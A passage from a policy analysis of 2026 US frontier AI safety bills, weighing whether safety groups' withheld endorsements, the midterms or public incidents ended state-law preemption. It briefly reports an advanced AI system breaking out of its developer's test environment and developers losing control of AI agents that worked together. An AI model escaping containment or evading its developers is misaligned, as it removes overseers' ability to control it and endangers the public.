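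If that organisation found a present or impending risk of catastrophe, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill defined a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from causes such as a cyberattack or a model evading human control. The Secretary could then order the company to stop developing the model, releasing it or using it internally. A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order.

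The sponsors also narrowed the bill's preemption clause, and at least one group that had withheld its support could claim some credit. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had opposed the June draft because it considered the clause too broad, but had offered to work with the sponsors, a position close to "oppose unless amended". After the change, Public Knowledge called the bill the best proposal so far. Lori Trahan's office said in a release that the change had addressed the group's central concern.

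This is the most direct evidence from 2026 that withholding endorsement changed a bill, because Public Knowledge objected to a particular clause, the sponsors rewrote it, and the group then supported the bill. But the account comes from a sponsor who had a strong reason to flatter a new ally. ARI and others had also criticized the clause, so Public Knowledge may have added little pressure.

The concession also suited a consumer group better than a safety group. States kept their authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection, but they still couldn't impose new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risks. The official summary named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The summary gave no end date for this ban, whereas the June ban would have expired after three years, so the narrower ban may have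 been the longer one.

Another drawback of the revision was that FRONTIER left out the June draft's protections for whistleblowers, as the online commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out. Employees could report a danger to the government but might lose their jobs for doing so. FRONTIER covered only the parts of the draft that concerned the Commerce Department, so the sponsors may have meant to handle whistleblowers in another bill.

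Most safety groups welcomed FRONTIER anyway. In *What They're Saying*, a release from Lori Trahan's office, LawAI's Charlie Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he expected passing it to be a "pretty heavy lift". Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said it was much better than the June draft but still had important issues. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Their qualified support let these groups keep asking for changes without threatening the bill.

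### September: minimum terms for the Senate

By September, the most likely route to a law was through the Senate. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised a Reuters report on talks between the majority leader, John Thune, his fellow Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They were considering whether to require developers to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophe, and whether to let the government block unsafe models. Their bill would also have overridden state AI laws.

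Maria Cantwell, the lead Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, soon raised concerns about the talks publicly, according to Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026). Cantwell had proposed the alternative climate bill of 2009. In October she published her own framework of six principles (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

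On 16 September, twenty organisations and five individuals sent the Senate their minimum terms in a letter published by ARI (2026). They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, not the companies, and for mandatory independent evaluations, including before companies used models internally. They also said Congress should set a floor that states could exceed, and shouldn't "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

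The signatories ranged from AI safety groups to Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. They also included Public Citizen, which had opposed the American climate bill in 2009 as too weak, and Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act. Public Knowledge and Encode had praised FRONTIER, which overrode state safety laws and let companies write their own plans within federal limits, but they also signed, demanding more from the next bill.

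The letter was a weak form of withholding endorsement. It named no bill and didn't threaten to oppose one that fell short, and the senators hadn't published a text that the groups could refuse to endorse. It did make it embarrassing for any signatory to back a weaker bill later, since the group would have to explain why. That is a mild version of the public promise that Thomas Schelling thought could strengthen a bargainer's position.

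### October: Anthropic's draft

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A company spokesperson said the bill reflected proposals Anthropic had promoted since June, and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

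The draft would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours. Companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

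These thresholds were close to FRONTIER's, and critics objected more to the procedure. FRONTIER would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model and then defend the order, while Anthropic's draft would require Commerce to persuade a federal court first. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the judge would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Encode's Calvin, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", noted that it didn't tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

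LawAI's Bullock focused on the evaluators. FRONTIER would have licensed them, but Anthropic's draft would have let them certify themselves. He expected self-certified evaluators to compete by offering companies the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft also would have given Commerce no power to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so after preemption only Congress could have tightened the rules.

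Anthropic's preemption clause covered much the same state safety laws as FRONTIER's and likewise left child safety laws alone. But it was also meant to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it even harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. For a group that cares most about stopping such models, the draft might have been worse than the fallback.

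Critics did find some provisions better than FRONTIER's. Hashim praised its rules on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research. In the bargaining models, a company that expects strict regulation can gain by offering a weaker law first, but these provisions suggest that Anthropic wanted to do more than block stricter laws. Hashim thought the company was motivated by fear of arbitrary treatment by a government that had already targeted it.

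Within days, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, connects the promise to several days of criticism from safety advocates, and the timing makes that connection convincing. But promising more precise wording is a small concession, and Anthropic cares more than most companies about its reputation among safety advocates.

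### December: three bills without preemption

On 19 November, about two weeks after the midterm elections, House members published outlines of two new proposals. The Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy proposed the SAFE AI Act, and Trahan proposed a revised FRONTIER Act. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three bills the next day in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and the paper called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

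| Proposal | Stronger state safety laws | How the government could stop a model | Republican sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, July | Overridden | Order from the Secretary of Commerce | Three |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Overridden | Commerce asks a federal court | Not introduced |
| FRONTIER, revised | Kept | Power to block dangerous models | None |
| MONITOR | Kept | Release needs prior approval | None |
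| SAFE | Kept | Secretary of Commerce can block release | One |

MONITOR would be a licensing system much like the one the invented campaign group has always wanted. SAFE would put government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet government safety standards. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require human oversight of their development. FRONTIER still had no binding federal safety standards.

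### Did the objections change the bills?

Safety groups can't claim much credit for the power to block dangerous models. FRONTIER already included it in July, and Senate negotiators were discussing it before the September letter, which didn't specifically ask for it.

The letter's first demand was for government-set standards, which SAFE includes. But Trahan's revised FRONTIER doesn't include them, even though she had worked closely with several of the signatories. If the letter had been decisive, its influence should have been easiest to see in her bill.

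Legislators mostly attributed their interest in stricter rules to events. When Obernolte and Trahan introduced FRONTIER, Trahan's office released a statement in which their Republican cosponsor, Erin Houchin, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. Schiff, who called for legislation three days before the letter, cited expert warnings and developers losing control of AI agents that had worked together (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). In November, Beyer also mentioned recent incidents and expert warnings, according to a release from Sara Jacobs's office (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

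Politicians would rather say they responded to a danger than that they gave in to a lobby, so their statements aren't conclusive. But Houchin and Schiff spoke before the letter, which began with the summer's incidents. The incidents probably did more than the groups to make strict rules respectable.

They don't explain the end of preemption nearly as well. A legislator alarmed by escaping models might just as easily want one strict national system and no state laws. Safety groups had opposed preemption since June, yet it remained in the July bill, the Senate talks and Anthropic's draft, so their opposition alone doesn't explain why it disappeared in November.

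The elections fit the timing better. Democrats won control of Congress and will take over in January, so Trahan had less need for a Republican partner and could drop the preemption clause. Obernolte had wanted preemption from the start, and he and his Republican cosponsor presented FRONTIER as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But the elections don't explain everything, since Maloy, a Republican, praised SAFE for letting Utah set its own safeguards.

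Public opinion probably helped, but it doesn't easily explain the timing. Transformer, the AI policy newsletter that Hashim edits, published a poll that found voters wanted the next president to support a slowdown in AI. The poll appeared in the same week as SAFE and MONITOR, too late to explain them. Voters already disliked AI in the spring, when Obernolte and Trahan were still negotiating a bill that preempted state laws. The incidents may have made that dislike matter more to politicians without changing how many people felt it.

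Most likely, the elections freed Democrats to drop preemption, and safety groups helped persuade them to do it. If ARI, Encode and the others had said in September that preemption was an acceptable concession, Trahan would have had a good reason to keep the clause and retain Obernolte's support. If this is right, withholding support mattered, but less than the elections did.

### What the stronger bills cost

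The July version of FRONTIER had three Republican sponsors. By December, Obernolte hadn't formally joined the new version, though Trahan was still talking to him. SAFE had one Republican sponsor and MONITOR had none. Democratic majorities alone won't overcome a Senate filibuster or a veto by President Trump.

Any December bill that Congress doesn't pass lapses when the new Congress meets in January. With only a month left, sponsors gave up little by asking for a lot, so the stronger bills show what they now want to be seen supporting, but not yet what they would accept in a negotiation.

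It isn't clear that holding out lost anything, because there is little sign that the July bill could have passed. LegiScan's legislative record, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows only that the House referred the bill to committee on the day its sponsors introduced it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had approved eleven AI bills by 17 September, but none had reached the floor. Most safety groups had praised FRONTIER by then, so their refusal can't have held it up.

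Campaigners also had a better fallback than in earlier years. Without a federal law, the state laws stayed in force, and the White House had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. A group that opposed the July bill over preemption therefore risked losing federal audits and emergency orders, but it protected existing state laws.

Delay is the larger drawback of holding out for SAFE. FRONTIER's July version gave officials 180 days to write its main rules. SAFE would grant emergency powers almost immediately but delay most of its other measures for 18 months. If the yearly risk of irreversible harm were 30%, as in the earlier example, the chance of such harm before those measures took effect would be 41%. But the delay counts against holding out for SAFE only if a quicker, weaker bill had enough votes to pass.

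### Records that would settle it

The best evidence would be Trahan's drafts written between July and November, with her staff's notes on who asked for each change. If preemption disappeared from a draft before the elections, the midterms can't be the main explanation. If it disappeared the week after, the groups have a weaker claim to credit. Obernolte's reasons for not joining the new version would show whether he left over preemption.

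The talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar included preemption two days before the letter arrived, so a Senate draft from late September would provide a separate test of whether they reconsidered it. Private messages to senators would be more useful than the letter if the groups used them to say which bills they would actively oppose.

Next year a committee may vote on an amendment that restores preemption to one of these bills. Members who supported preemption in the summer and then voted against it could be asked why. The most revealing case would be a bill that needed a few Republican votes and could get them only by overriding state laws. Safety groups would then have to decide whether to hold to their minimum terms, and legislators would learn how much damage the groups' opposition did.

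### The data centre moratorium

Some politicians made demands that went far beyond any of these bills, though this did not amount to refusing to endorse a weaker measure. In March, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a moratorium on building data centres, which frontier AI companies need to train and run their models. In September, Sanders helped unveil a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

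In March, Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, argued in *Press Play To Continue* that campaigns to pause AI would hurt moderate safety policy. He didn't believe that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing populists could win over 60 senators. If it came close, he feared, safety campaigners would be among the weakest members of an alliance worried about jobs, electricity and big technology companies, so politicians would pass the popular parts of its agenda and postpone the hard ones, such as an international treaty. He also argued that a pause in the United States alone could push AI development into countries with less democratic control over it.

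Leicht also denied that moderates would gain from a positive radical flank effect. That effect requires moderates who want a gentler version of the radicals' demand, but the Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman had rejected the moratorium's premise within hours. If other moderates did borrow from the campaign, Leicht expected them to take its popular language about jobs and leave out catastrophic risk.

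But Leicht also predicted that legislators would condemn the moratorium to show that their own proposals weren't hostile to technology. If doing so makes it easier for them to support audits and safety plans, the moderates gain after all, as moderates in the Austrian climate experiment did when they distanced themselves from radical tactics.

### Replies to Leicht

Leicht's critics responded to his broader warning that a popular movement would abandon the issue of existential risk and damage the field's reputation for expertise. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First, who called this view "anti-politics". McCoy argued that Congress would legislate on AI anyway, that organised groups of voters would shape the result, and that the law would leave out safety advocates' concerns if they stayed away.

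John Sherman, who runs a group that explains AI's dangers to the public, wanted campaigners to start with people's worries about their children or a local data centre and then lead them to existential risk. He thought those who refused were making no progress. According to the article, existential risk already came last among the public's AI worries in a 2025 poll, so an alliance could hardly push it lower. But its low ranking is also a reason for the fear that a popular alliance would trade it away.

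The rest of the year went better for moderate policy than Leicht had feared. Four months after the moratorium, three Republicans sponsored a bill requiring independent checks on frontier developers, which was close to the second step of his plan. He called FRONTIER "actually worth going for". The later bills concentrated on dangerous models, so jobs and data centres didn't draw attention away from catastrophic risk. None of this shows that the moratorium helped. The incidents had made the danger vivid, and perhaps moderate bills would have advanced further without Sanders's campaign.

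A gentler version of the pause has since appeared in SAFE's limits on how fast AI abilities can grow, but legislators may have taken the idea from the AI industry. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the government to support work on ways to slow automated AI research. Whitesides's office said a House bill to monitor self-improving AI systems was a direct response to that statement. Moderates probably found a request from the people building the technology more reassuring than one from Sanders.

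On 7 December, California legislators introduced a package of bills that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The June draft in Congress would have barred the state for three years from enforcing such a moratorium, because it regulates how companies develop models. The bills must still pass the legislature, where SB 53 lost its audit requirement the year before.
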